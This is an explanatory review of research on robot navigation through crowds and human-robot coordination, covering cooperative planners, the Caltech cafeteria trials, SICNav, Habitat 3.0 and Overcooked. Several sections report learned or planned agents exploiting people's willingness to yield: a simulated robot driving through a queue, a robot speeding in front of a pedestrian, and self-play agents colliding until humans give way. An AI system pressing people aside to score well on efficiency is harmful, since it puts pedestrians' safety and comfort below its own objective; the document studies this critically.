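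## Crossing a crowded cafeteria: the case for modelling cooperation

At a doorway, a robot can let one person through and then follow. In a cafeteria at lunchtime, it may have a dozen people around it, with more arriving all the time, so a robot that waits for everyone to pass may not move until lunch is over. People get through because those around them make a little room. Since 2010, some researchers have argued that robots must also expect people to make room for them. However, a robot that expects this may push its way through.

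### How caution stops a robot

Robot path planners commonly predict where each person will go, then look for a route that avoids all the predicted positions. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how this fails in dense crowds. The planner finds no path that counts as safe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours. Trautman and Krause called this the freezing robot problem.

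Suppose two people are walking towards a robot with 2.0 metres of free space between them, and the robot needs 0.8 metres to pass. The planner can't predict their positions exactly, so it allows for a range of possible positions for each person, which extends 0.2 metres further into the gap for every second of prediction. The free gap t seconds ahead is therefore 2.0 − 0.4t metres. At three seconds it is 0.8 metres, just wide enough. At four seconds it is 0.4 metres, and no path between them counts as safe, even if they never move closer together.

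Better prediction would help here. If the uncertainty band around each person grew by only 0.1 metres per second, the gap would still be 1.2 metres wide four seconds ahead. Some planners keep the bands narrow however far ahead they predict, because the robot will have new measurements before it arrives. But if the two people are only 0.5 metres apart, even a perfect prediction leaves the robot 0.3 metres short of the 0.8 metres it needs. It could get through if each person moved 15 centimetres aside, but a planner that predicts people's paths without regard to the robot can't predict that they will make room for it.

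Trautman's doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), generalises the argument. Even if a planner knew exactly where everybody would walk, each additional person would take up more of a fixed floor area, so the best remaining path would get longer or pass closer to someone, until no acceptable path was left. Uncertainty can only make this worse, because it adds places where somebody might be. Trautman grants that more precise prediction works in sparse crowds, but he attributes the failure in dense ones to the assumption that people will walk the same way whatever the robot does.

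Footage from outside a university building in Zurich supports him. When one person walked into a group coming the other way, the group spread out to let them through. Trautman took ten such crossings and gave two planners the same start and destination as the person walking. The planner that predicted people would make room took nearly the same routes as the real walkers. The other planner usually went round the outside, and its paths were on average 6 per cent longer than the walkers'. But the people in the footage could not react to a simulated robot, and the gap had already opened for the real walker. The test could therefore show that a planner predicted the gap, but not that people would open one for a robot.

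### Interacting Gaussian processes

A cooperation model is a prediction method that treats people's movements and the robot's as responses to each other. Trautman and Krause proposed one called interacting Gaussian processes.

The model begins with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot. Each prediction is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves, so it gives many possible paths, some more probable than others. Recorded tracks of real pedestrians determine how smooth and how straight the probable paths are. If a person's destination is known, the model treats it as a measurement of where the path ends, which also narrows the range of possible paths in between.

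The next step links these predictions by making near-collisions improbable:

P(all paths) ∝ P(robot's path) × P(first person's path) × … × ψ

The term ψ is a product of factors, one for every pair and every moment:

1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the pair at that moment, h sets the safety margin, and α sets how strongly the model penalises closeness. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when the two are in the same spot, 0.40 when they are a distance h apart, and 0.87 at twice that distance. Because all the factors multiply, a single near-collision makes the whole combination of paths improbable.

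Suppose h is 0.5 metres and the robot drives midway between two people whose centres are 1.0 metre apart. It passes 0.5 metres from each, and the two factors multiply to 0.16. If both people move 25 centimetres aside, the product rises to 0.46. Considered alone, each person is less likely to step aside than to walk straight on. If stepping aside is 0.7 times as likely for each, the combination in which both do so scores 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.46 = 0.23, compared with 0.16 if neither does, so the model assigns a higher probability to both making room.

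Finally, the computer samples many combinations of paths, picks the most probable one, and takes the robot's path from it. The robot takes the first step along that path, the sensors measure where everyone is, and the calculation starts again. The formula treats the robot's path the same way as everyone else's, so the model predicts that the robot will bend its path too.

### 488 runs at lunchtime

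Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the method in a Caltech cafeteria. Over about three months they attempted around 800 runs and collected data on 488. The robot had to travel six metres through a 20-square-metre area between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. The diners followed no script, though signs at the doors warned them about the robot and the filming. Overhead cameras tracked them and gave the planner the positions of the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Diners had barely noticed an earlier version of the robot, so the team gave it a torso-sized frame, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

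An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot. If it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, the operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe. "Unsafe" therefore meant that the operator expected a collision, a judgement that could be biased if the operator knew which planner was running.

| Planner | How it worked | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
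| Non-cooperative | Predicted each person separately, with several possible destinations, and avoided the predicted paths | 126 | 80 (63%) |
| Basic cooperative | Interacting Gaussian processes with one destination per person | 89 | 25 (28%) |
| Extended cooperative | The same with several possible destinations | 108 | 21 (19%) |
| Reactive | Drove straight ahead and adjusted only its speed | 80 (the remainder) | None, by design |
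| Human | One of six people steered by remote control | 85 | None, by definition |

The non-cooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the extended cooperative planner, the best of the cooperative ones, but this overstates the difference because the non-cooperative planner faced denser crowds. It did 59 per cent of its runs in the more crowded conditions, compared with 31 per cent for the extended planner. If the cooperative planners had faced the same mix of densities as the non-cooperative one, and failed as often at each density as they actually did, the basic version would have been unsafe in about 42 per cent of runs and the extended version in about 32 per cent, which is still half the non-cooperative planner's rate.

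Trautman and colleagues attribute the non-cooperative planner's failures to the freezing robot problem. The planner found no safe way through the crowd, so the robot crept along the walls of the test area and could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting the walls. Some of its failures may therefore have come from hitting walls rather than people.

The reactive planner failed in a different way. It planned half a second ahead, the time the robot needed to stop, and chose the fastest safe speed up to 0.3 metres per second. It worked much like a factory arm that stops before anyone can reach it. The operator never had to intervene, but above 0.55 people per square metre the robot stood still until the crowd thinned. The researchers had deliberately kept this planner simple, and it couldn't steer round anyone. Its failure shows that stopping alone isn't enough in a crowd, but a reactive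 planner that could also steer might have done better.

The crowd density the best planner could handle is less clear. The 2013 paper reports that it performed comparably with human operators at densities near 1 person per square metre, while the journal version, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), puts the figure at nearly 0.8. The detailed results favour the lower figure. In the two most crowded groups of runs, the best planner was unsafe in all five of its attempts, and Trautman and colleagues write that every planner consistently failed above 0.8. The comparison with human operators also covers only crossing time. It can't cover safety, because the researchers treated every human-operated run as safe by definition.

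The experiment doesn't establish why the cooperative planners did better. In Amsterdam, nearly everyone got out of the way of a robot that made no predictions. The diners at Caltech might likewise have walked round any slow robot that kept moving through the middle of the room. The reactive planner took that route without predicting cooperation, but it stopped when the crowd was dense, so its runs can't show whether people would have made way if it had kept going. The cooperative robot also kept moving when someone blocked it, by turning on the spot in search of a new path. One diner moved round with it, always staying in front, which the researchers call the "robot dance". They suggest that such movement made the robot easier to understand than the reactive one, which stopped. People may have responded to this movement as much as to the paths the robot chose.

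A later test could not settle this either. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) ran a newer version of the cooperative planner through recordings of real pedestrians. It came within 30 centimetres of someone in 15 per cent of 61 runs, compared with 50 per cent for a widely used reactive planner and 5 per cent for the people in the recordings. But recorded pedestrians can't make room for a robot, so the test measured how well the planner fits into gaps that people made for each other.

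### Counting on people to move

Trautman and Krause anticipated the objection that a robot that relies on people to move may push its way through. They rejected a simpler model in which everyone gives way to whatever path the robot takes, because it assumes that the robot can control the crowd. They warned that this model would produce an "obnoxious" robot that was overaggressive and potentially dangerous. Treating the robot as one agent among several removes that assumption, but the planner still relies on people to do some of the avoiding, and how much depends on the model.

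A simulation in *Prediction-for-CompAction* (2024) shows how this can go wrong. Its cooperative planner reserves less space for each person because it expects them to move, so it finds gaps in a crowd that would otherwise look solid. When simulated pedestrians lined up at a narrow door, the robot drove almost straight through the line and many of them had to stand aside, which the paper calls "abuse of cooperation". The robot took a shorter path than a non-cooperative one but passed closer to people. Safety was slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant.

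Something similar happened with real people in an experiment described in *SHINE* (2024). A robot running a planner called Guidance-MPCC sped up to pass in front of a pedestrian. The pedestrian had been walking straight, and it was clear where they were going, but they had to curve out of the robot's way. This would count as a success on a measure of the robot's efficiency.

People may also decline to make room. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) tested this with 80 people in Michigan and Toulouse in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*. Two people at a time built towers from coloured blocks at tables around a cramped room while a robot drove back and forth between the tables. The robot used five prediction methods, ranging from ignoring people to planning on the assumption that they would cooperate. People often did not return the robot's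 cooperation, and the method that assumed they would was no better than simpler ones. More efficient travel by the robot often made the people slower and less comfortable.

These results don't contradict the ones from Caltech, since the settings were so different. A diner crossing an open floor can easily step aside, but someone carrying blocks between crowded tables has less room and a task to finish. The same study found that the usual measure of prediction accuracy, the average distance between predicted and actual positions, did not reliably indicate how well the robot would navigate. This supports part of Trautman's argument, that better prediction of people's paths does not by itself make a robot navigate better. But the study also shows that adding an assumption of cooperation does not always solve the problem.

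Some people can't move aside. The example with two walkers assumed that stepping aside was 0.7 times as likely as walking on. For someone with a walking frame next to a wall, the right figure may be close to zero. Trautman replies that observations eventually outweigh the model's assumptions. If the person still hasn't moved as the robot gets closer, the prediction changes and the robot goes round them. He reports that this happened in the cafeteria.

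Waiting to see whether a person moves aside is reasonable for a slow robot with space to go round. At 0.3 metres per second, a robot two metres from someone standing still has more than six seconds to change its plan. A delivery robot at 5 mph has about 0.9 seconds. Waiting also doesn't protect people who have difficulty moving. If someone with a walking frame struggles out of the way, the model's prediction was correct, so the robot doesn't change its plan.

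Developers can remove a robot's incentive to exploit people by changing the simulation in which they train or test it. In *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026), whose experiments all took place in simulation, 20 simulated people avoid each other but ignore the robot, so it gains nothing by driving at them. But because nobody makes room for the robot, this setup can't test whether a planner would make good use of room that real people offered.

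Another approach is to join people who are already going the right way, as the robot in *HiCrowd* (2026) does. In 20 trials in a busy science museum during a holiday, it often had to get past about ten people, and the researchers saw no collisions or freezing. The visitors had no part in the experiment, but a supervisor walked with the robot and held a handle that it needed in order to drive itself. Visitors may well have been making way for the supervisor.

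### SICNav: predicting responses within a safety limit

The Caltech planner only makes near-collisions improbable, whereas *SICNav* (Safe and Interactive Crowd Navigation; Samavi, Han and colleagues, 2023) requires every plan to keep a minimum distance between the robot and each person. The planner works out the robot's path and people's responses to that path together. It assumes that each person follows reciprocal collision avoidance, a rule from crowd simulation under which everyone does a share of the avoiding.

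This limit is less strict than it sounds. It applies to people's predicted positions, which include any step aside the planner expects them to take. The software also lets a plan break the limit at a heavy penalty, because otherwise it might find no plan at all. Much of the protection in practice comes from replanning ten times a second. If someone doesn't move as predicted, the robot only has to avoid them until the next plan is ready.

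The researchers tested SICNav with real people in a five-by-nine-metre laboratory. One, two or three people crossed the room while a 20-kilogram wheeled robot crossed in another direction or alongside one of them. Over 80 runs, the researchers compared SICNav with a planner that had the same safety limit but assumed that people would keep their current speed and direction.

| People in the room | Average distance from the shortest path | Average time too close to someone |
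|---|---|---|
| One | Not reported as a figure | SICNav 0.12 s, comparison planner 0.00 s |
| Two | SICNav 0.13 m, comparison planner 0.30 m | SICNav 0.38 s, comparison planner 0.26 s |
| Three | SICNav 0.17 m, comparison planner 0.27 m | SICNav 0.36 s, comparison planner 0.77 s |

SICNav kept to a more direct path, often by slowing down and letting people cross first instead of swerving. The robot counted as too close when its body was less than 35 centimetres from the centre of a person's. By that measure, SICNav spent less time too close when there were three people, but slightly more when there were one or two. Only 20 of the 80 runs involved three people, so the evidence that it is safer in a crowd is weak.

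The researchers also had two people walk straight at the robot without trying to avoid it. SICNav predicted that they would go round it, and when they didn't, the robot backed away until they stopped, then drove round one of them to its destination. This is a better response to the objection about people who refuse to move than a theoretical argument would be, though it was a single demonstration in a room with space behind the robot.

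### Jack in Munich

The group later used SICNav outside the laboratory on a robot called Jack. According to heise online's *TUM*, the algorithms let Jack move through crowds "as safely as a human". The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2025) names delivery robots and wheelchairs as likely first uses.

The published field results are more modest. In *Deploying SICNav in the Field*, Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues (2025) report that the robot drove itself for 6.73 kilometres in and around the Munich campus over one hour and 51 minutes. A person had to take control 49 times, or about once every 137 metres. More than half of the takeovers were on pavements and nearby pedestrian areas. The researchers think the rate was higher there partly because the robot could not detect steps going down and sometimes tried to drive off the pavement. Many of the takeovers may therefore have had nothing to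 do with people, but the paper doesn't give a separate figure for those that did.

The surroundings were also much emptier than the cafeteria at its busiest. The robot detected an average of about three people at a time. To keep the calculation fast enough, it predicted the responses of only the two people it was closest to colliding with and treated everyone else as a fixed obstacle. In a dense crowd, that could bring back part of the freezing robot problem, because the planner would not account for a third person making room.

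The field test did not compare SICNav with another planner, and its advantage in the laboratory may not carry over. In the laboratory, a motion capture system measured everyone's position precisely, but outdoors the robot relied on its own sensors. In a simulated corridor 1.75 metres wide with three people, the differences between the planners shrank as the researchers added larger errors to the measurements. A good model of how people respond is presumably less useful if the robot can't locate them accurately.

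### Adding prediction to a social force model

The two automatic controllers in the Taiwanese comfort studies, one based on distance and the other on projected time to collision, are social force models. *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (Jafari, Tsai and Liu, 2026) added prediction to both. The new versions calculate the imaginary push from the person over the next two seconds, assuming that the person and the robot keep their current velocities, and steer by the average. They do not predict that the person will respond to the robot, so they are not cooperation models.

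Ten male students, average age 23, each walked towards the robot 20 times in a corridor 3.2 metres wide. The researchers asked them to react to it as they would to a bicycle on a pavement. By the researchers' measurements, basing the push on time to collision made the encounters safer, as it had in their earlier work. Adding prediction made little difference to the safety measurements and no statistically significant difference to the ratings of comfort, smoothness, distance or speed.

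This agrees with Trautman's view that predicting individuals better is not enough, but hardly tests that view. The robot faced one person in a wide corridor, with plenty of room to pass, so there was no crowd to make it freeze. The researchers also note that they did not tune the predictive versions separately and tried only one prediction period.

In one filmed test, a pedestrian refused to cooperate and repeatedly got in the robot's way as it tried to overtake him at up to 2.0 metres per second. The robot adjusted each time, which is encouraging for a method that doesn't count on people to move, though this was only one demonstration. In the main trials, the two controllers based on time to collision slowed the robot early and nearly stopped it just before it reached the person. Some participants took this for hesitation and felt less comfortable, even though the robot was leaving them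 a larger safety margin.

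## Tidying a simulated house together: what Habitat 3.0 found

A robot that learns by trial and error needs far more practice than real people could give it. In one experiment, a robot needed about 200 million steps to learn to follow someone around a house. Because it trained in a simulator, this took roughly four days and its collisions hurt nobody.

In 2023, a team at Meta released Habitat 3.0, a simulator of furnished homes that a robot shares with a simulated person (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023). The team modelled the robot on Spot, a four-legged machine with an arm, and tested it in ten homes that it had not seen in training. The paper reports that the robot learned to yield, and that tests with simulated partners can indicate which robot will work better with real people. Its own figures only partly support each claim, and later work with the same simulator helps explain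 why.

The simulated people vary in looks and build, but they walk in a simple way. A path planner finds the shortest route to the next destination and divides it into short straight stretches. The figure turns on the spot to face the end of the first stretch, then moves straight ahead while a recording of one left and one right step loops. In the task where the robot has to follow a person, nothing in this procedure makes the person slow down or step aside for the robot.

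### Following someone at one to two metres

In this task the robot has to find the person, then stay one to two metres away and keep facing them as they walk to one random point after another. A test run ends after 1,500 steps, or earlier if the two collide.

Puig and colleagues compared two controllers. The scripted one had a map, took the shortest path to the person, and backed off whenever it came within 1.5 metres of them. The learned one had no map. It had a depth camera and a detector that registered whether a person was in view, and the simulator always gave it the person's distance and direction, even through walls.

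| | Scripted | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the robot found the person | 100% | 97% |
| Share of the possible following time spent at the right distance, facing the person | 51% | 44% |
| Rate of backing up or nearly stopping when close to the person | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Runs that ended in a collision | 52% | 51% |

The learned robot collided with the person in half of its runs, and it backed up or stopped slightly less often than the scripted controller. Puig and colleagues therefore exaggerate when they say on their project page that it yields space to people, "ensuring their unobstructed movement".

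The paper calls this kind of yielding "emergent", meaning that it arose in training without anyone programming it. How far that is true depends on the reward, the score that the robot learned to maximise. At each step, the part of the reward for distance worked like this:

| Distance to the person | Reward for that step |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 m | The distance gained since the last step, in metres |
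| Between 1 and 2 m | 2 points |
| More than 2 m | The distance closed since the last step, in metres |

A robot that drifted from 1.1 to 0.9 metres therefore lost 2 points at every step until it moved away again, and the formula also rewarded it for backing away. A collision ended the run and any chance of further points. The designers didn't tell the robot how to make room, and it seems to have learned on its own the three-point turn it used in one example. But they had built the goal of keeping clear of people into the reward.

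The collision rate is also a poor guide to what would happen in a real home, because the simulated person never tried to avoid the robot. In Amsterdam, by contrast, people nearly always gave way to a robot that never did. A real person who turned round in a hallway and saw a robot would probably stop, but the simulated one kept walking, and the robot might have a wall behind it. The robot and the simulated person both had a top speed of 2.5 metres per second, the pace of the runner in the factory example, at which a person covers 1.5 metres in 0.6 seconds. This may be why the scripted controller did no better, even with a map and a rule to back off.

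### Lower collision rates in later tests

Other researchers have since reported much lower collision rates. *TrackVLA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced EVT-Bench, a following test built on Habitat 3.0. Its simulated people walk at 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second and use a standard method to avoid collisions, and the robot may stay up to three metres away. In the basic version of the test, the paper's controller, also called TrackVLA, collided with the person in 1.65 per cent of runs, compared with about 40 per cent for most earlier methods.

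That result did not carry over to a different test. Hu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *CST-WM* that TrackVLA collided in 41 per cent of runs in a following test on the original Habitat 3.0. Their own controller's collision rate rose from 1.41 per cent on EVT-Bench to 30 per cent on Habitat 3.0, or 27 per cent if they also trained it there. The two tests differ in several ways, including how the people walk, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

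The definition of a collision also affects these figures. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) explains that an EVT-Bench run counts as a collision when the robot comes within half a metre of the person it is following. The rate excludes collisions with anyone else.

A collision rate also doesn't show who was responsible. *VLX-Go* (2026) analyses 1,405 EVT-Bench runs in which other people were walking about. Further training reduced collisions from 170 to 142, and the entire reduction was in collisions that happened while the robot was driving forwards. In 86 of the remaining 142, the robot was slow, stopped or reversing. In some of those, a person may have walked into a stationary robot, and others may have resembled the accident in Tempe, where a robot reversed into a pedestrian. The logs don't record which of these happened, or which person the robot touched.

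### Tidying up with an unfamiliar partner

In Habitat 3.0's second task, a robot and a person have to move two objects to new places in the house. The robot knows where the objects are, where they belong and where the person is, but not which object the person means to fetch. It chooses from a list of ready-made skills, such as going to an object or picking it up. If it comes within 1.5 metres of the person, its current skill stops and it has to choose again, which gives it regular chances to back off.

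Puig and colleagues measure the benefit of having the robot as relative efficiency. This is the number of steps the person needs alone, divided by the number the pair needs together. A pair that finishes in half the steps has a relative efficiency of 200 per cent, and anything below 100 means that the robot slowed the person down. (The formula printed in the paper can't produce the 200 per cent in its own example. It divides by the larger of the pair's steps and the maximum allowed, which always gives the maximum.)

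The researchers trained robots with different sets of simulated partners. "Planned" partners followed a script about which objects to move, while "learned" partners started with random behaviour and improved by practising with the robot. They then tested every robot with the same ten partners, about two thirds of which were new to it. Working with an unfamiliar partner is called zero-shot coordination.

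| Partners in training | Success with training partners | Success with the ten test partners | Collisions with training partners | Collisions with the ten test partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learned | 98.5% | 50.9% | 12% | 25% |
| One planned | 91.2% | 50.4% | 9% | 23% |
| Two planned | 66.9% | 70.2% | 10% | 15% |
| Three planned | 77.8% | 71.8% | 12% | 17% |
| Four planned | 72.4% | 71.3% | 9% | 16% |
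| Eight learned | 92.2% | 48.5% | 15% | 26% |

The robots trained with only one partner learned a division of labour that suited that partner. If the partner always fetches the cup, the robot soon learns to fetch the book, and the pair works quickly and rarely fails. With a new partner who always fetches the book, the robot still goes for the book, and nobody moves the cup. The robot trained with one planned partner succeeded nearly always with some test partners and almost never with others, for an average success rate of about half.

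A robot trained with partners that sometimes fetched the cup and sometimes the book couldn't rely on a fixed habit. It had to respond to what the partner was doing, which made it slower with familiar partners but more dependable with new ones. Training with eight learned partners didn't have this effect because they turned out too much alike, even though the researchers had started each from different random behaviour to encourage different habits.

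Collisions roughly doubled when robots trained with a single partner worked with the test partners, the paper's clearest sign that how well a robot collaborates affects safety as well as speed. But robots trained with varied partners also collided more often with the test partners than with their training partners. The test partners differed mainly in which objects they moved, and none was unusually slow or likely to change plans. Puig and colleagues suggest that training may need other kinds of variety, such as different walking speeds.

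In a further experiment, the researchers trained a robot with the same three planned partners but without the basic movements, such as stepping back or turning, that it could use to make way. With the test partners, its collision rate rose from 17 to 33 per cent. Its success rate also rose, from 72 to 77 per cent, and its relative efficiency rose from 102 to 112 per cent, because it no longer spent time getting out of the way. A developer who looked only at these two measures would have chosen this robot despite its extra collisions.

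### The same problem in a cooking game

The problem had become prominent four years earlier through a much simpler simulation. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it, repeating this as many times as they can. Some of the software agents learned by self-play, in which an agent practises with a copy of itself.

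Self-play had worked very well in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake only helps the player. In a shared task, a partner's mistake hurts both. In one example from the paper, a player in a competitive game expects 3 points but gets 7 because the opponent blunders. In the cooperative version, the player makes a choice that would earn both of them 8 points if the partner did what was expected, but the partner does something else and they get 1.

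Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing together and trained software to imitate them. The self-play agents scored highly with their own copies but far worse with the imitation players. An agent that had practised with an imitation player did much better. When the researchers repeated the comparison with 60 real people, this agent scored higher in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best self-play method in the other two.

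The difference was smaller with real people, probably because they learned the agents' habits and adapted to them. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go round in the same direction, something like a keep-right rule that nobody had told the human players about. When they met a person coming the other way, they would "keep colliding until the human gives way". The imitation players sometimes walked into each other indefinitely, like two people trying to pass in a hallway, so the researchers had to add a rule that made them do something random after three steps in the same place.

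Carroll and colleagues also wondered whether self-play would work better if an agent practised in many different kitchens. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) tested this idea using a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchen layouts. In tests with people, the resulting agent scored higher than agents that practised with a varied population of partners. Practising in varied kitchens may therefore partly replace practising with varied partners, at least in this game.

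Another approach is for the agent to work out what kind of partner it has. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested such an agent in an online study with 119 people. The agent scored significantly higher than two rival agents, and people trusted it more than they trusted one of those rivals. The researchers slowed all the agents to human speed, so the advantage did not come from faster reactions.

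Coordination is harder in a house because walls often hide the partner. Habitat 3.0 avoided this problem by giving the robot the person's location. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to infer a hidden partner's location and habits from what it had seen earlier. In three games, the agent had the highest average score of the methods they compared. They also tested it with people in one of the games.

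It is unclear how far these results apply outside such games. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that the original Overcooked is not an adequate test even of coordination between software agents that have never met. Experiments with physical robots tend to be much smaller. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), for example, describes a pilot study in which five people did a construction task with a real robot arm.

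### Thirty people at a keyboard

Puig and colleagues also ran the tidying task with thirty people, who used a mouse and keyboard to control the human figure in the simulated house. Each person did ten runs alone, ten with the robot trained with one learned partner, and ten with the robot trained with three planned partners. The researchers varied the order because people got better with practice.

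Every run succeeded. People needed an estimated 1,253 steps alone, 937 with the one-partner robot and 1,015 with the three-partner robot. The robots therefore saved 25 and 19 per cent of the steps, which is a relative efficiency of 134 and 123 per cent. Both savings were very unlikely to be due to chance.

People deserve much of the credit for how well the robots did with them. Puig and colleagues saw them move out of the robot's way and change their plans once they had guessed which object it was going for. With simulated partners, the one-partner robot had failed about half the time because both went for the same object. A real person fetches the other object instead. Even with people adapting to them, the robots collided with the human figure in 12 and 13 per cent of runs.

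In a later study from the same lab, a robot directed by a language model slowed people down. *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) used the same simulator for more complicated chores, such as clearing a table in a particular order. The 129 participants needed about 3,047 steps alone and 2,370 when a second person controlled the robot. With a language model in control, they needed 3,443 or 4,268, depending on the model. By the earlier measure, relative efficiency was 129 per cent with a human partner, and 88 and 71 per cent with the two models. People still completed more than nine in ten of the tasks with the model-controlled robot, because they made up for its mistakes.

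These language models date from 2024, and current ones would probably plan the chores better. But the comparison shows that the gain in the first study depended on an easy task, with only two objects whose locations the robot knew from the start.

### Did the simulation predict which robot was better?

Puig and colleagues conclude that automated tests can give "an indication of the relative ordering" of robots when they work with real partners. If so, developers could use simulated partners to discard weak designs before involving people. The evidence comes from two robots, which they tested with both simulated and real partners.

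| | One-partner robot, simulated partners | Three-partner robot, simulated partners | One-partner robot, real people | Three-partner robot, real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Relative efficiency | 106% | 102% | 134% | 123% |
| Runs with a collision | 25% | 17% | 12% | 13% |
| Share of the objects that the robot moved | 45% | 53% | 36% | 44% |

The conclusion rests on two measures, relative efficiency and the share of objects the robot moved, on which the two robots ranked in the same order with simulated and real partners. The evidence is convincing for the share of objects, where the difference with real people was clear, but much weaker for efficiency. The simulated efficiency results, 106 and 102 per cent, varied so much between partners that they amount to a tie. With real people, the difference in completion time fell just short of significance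 (p = 0.0533), so a gap that large would turn up about once in 19 such experiments even if the robots were equally fast. With only two robots, the order would also match half the time by chance.

The other two measures are evidence against the claim. With simulated partners, the three-partner robot succeeded far more often and collided less, but both advantages disappeared with real people. The simulation exaggerated the advantage in success rate because the simulated partners did not adapt as people do.

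The study by Chang and colleagues includes a similar comparison. With a simulated partner, the two language models were almost level, at 3,295 and 3,229 steps, but with real people, the second model needed 19 per cent fewer steps than the first. The second model was much smaller and responded more than eight times as fast, and Chang and colleagues think this speed is what helped people.

Two robots and two language models are too few to establish how well such tests predict results with people in general. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a planned study that should provide better evidence. Its simulated partners have limits on perception and movement taken from research on human physiology. So far they behave roughly like real players but differ less from one another. The researchers plan to test whether the agents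 that score best with unfamiliar software partners also do best with people.

### No bodies, no sensors, no hurry

Participants in the Habitat 3.0 study encountered the robot only in simulation. A collision in the log involved no force or injury, so a brush against a sleeve counted the same as a blow that would knock someone over. They risked nothing by letting the robot come close, and the researchers did not measure how comfortable participants felt. With a real machine of that size in a narrow hallway, some people might back into the furniture. Others might keep further away, which could prevent collisions but would also take more time.

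The robot did not have to cope with real sensors either. It knew where the person was, had a perfect map for finding its way and could pick up objects instantly. When Puig and colleagues replaced these aids with skills that relied on the robot's simulated cameras and other onboard sensors, the three-partner robot's success rate with unfamiliar partners fell from 72 to 21 per cent. Its relative efficiency fell to 76 per cent, which was worse than no help at all. Retraining the robot to allow for failures of the new skills would probably have recovered part of the loss, but they did not do this. They reported no separate results for these skills with real people.

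Simulators can also make movement easier than it is in the real world. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) explains that in navigation tests on the Habitat platform, the robot is a cylinder that can't leave a map of the walkable floor. If a step would take it into a wall, the software either cancels the step or slides the robot back onto the map. A real robot might scrape the wall, get stuck or fall over.

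A simulator can pause while a robot computes its next movement. The controller by Hu and colleagues that cut collisions in the person-following test to 27 per cent took 267 seconds to choose each movement at its normal settings. The simulated person stood still until it had finished. For tests on a real four-legged robot, the researchers used a reduced version that made a new plan every 1.4 seconds. Someone walking at 1.25 metres per second covers 1.75 metres in that time, which is more than the width of the band in which Habitat 3.0's robot had to stay. The real robot followed a person successfully in 20 of 30 trials, compared with 14 of 30 for TrackVLA. A trial also counted as a failure if the robot lost the person for more than 6.8 seconds, so these figures do not measure how often it hit anyone.

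## Simulated crowds and how their assumptions change the result

Software that steers robots through crowds is usually trained, and often tested, mostly with simulated pedestrians. In Habitat 3.0's following task, the simulated person never made way for the robot. In most crowd simulators people do make way, but researchers choose the rule that determines how early and how far they move, and a robot that does well under one rule can do badly under another. Most simulators use either the social force model or optimal reciprocal collision avoidance.

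### The social force model

In the social force model, pedestrians move as if forces were pulling and pushing them. Helbing and Molnár explain in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* that these forces represent a person's motives rather than physical contact. A destination pulls the person forward, while other people and walls push them away. The model can also include other attractions, such as a friend.

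The simulator repeats the same calculation many times a second. It first compares each pedestrian's velocity with the one they would like, and accelerates them towards it:

pull = (desired velocity − current velocity) / τ

The pedestrian adjusts faster when τ is smaller. If τ is 0.5 seconds, someone walking at 1.0 metre per second who wants to walk at 1.3 speeds up by 0.6 metres per second every second.

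The simulator then adds a push directly away from each other person:

push = A exp((r − d) / B)

Here d is the distance between the two people's centres, and r is the value of d at which their bodies touch. A is the strength of the push on contact, and B determines how quickly it fades with distance. Suppose A is 25 metres per second squared, B is 0.08 metres and r is 0.6 metres. The push from someone standing 1.0 metre ahead is then only 0.17 metres per second squared, less than the pull of 0.6, so the walker keeps speeding up. At 0.8 metres the push is 2.05, and the walker brakes hard. Walls push in the same way. The simulator adds up all the forces, moves everyone a tiny step and repeats the calculation.

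Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Human Motion Models in Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used a version of the social force model with an added sideways push, which helps people whose paths cross to get round each other. They also tested the headed social force model, in which each pedestrian faces a particular way and rarely moves sideways or backwards.

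### Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA, works with velocities instead of forces. For each pair of agents, the simulator finds all the velocities that would make them collide within a set time. If they are on course to collide, it calculates the smallest change in their relative velocity that would prevent this. Each agent makes half of that change and relies on the other to make the rest. From the velocities that remain, the agent takes the one closest to heading straight for its destination at full speed. The simulator repeats this a fraction of a second later.

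When all agents follow the rule, they can pass each other smoothly without communicating. But the corridor experiment by Goyal and colleagues showed that real people and robots don't necessarily share the work equally.

Suppose a robot and a pedestrian, each 50 centimetres wide, approach head-on, both moving at 1.0 metre per second. To pass with their centres 60 centimetres apart, each moves 30 centimetres to the side under ORCA. If both can move sideways at 0.3 metres per second, this takes one second, during which they get two metres closer. A robot trained only with simulated pedestrians that follow ORCA can therefore wait until the pedestrian is two metres away. If its training rewards speed, it will probably learn to wait that long, because a straight path is faster.

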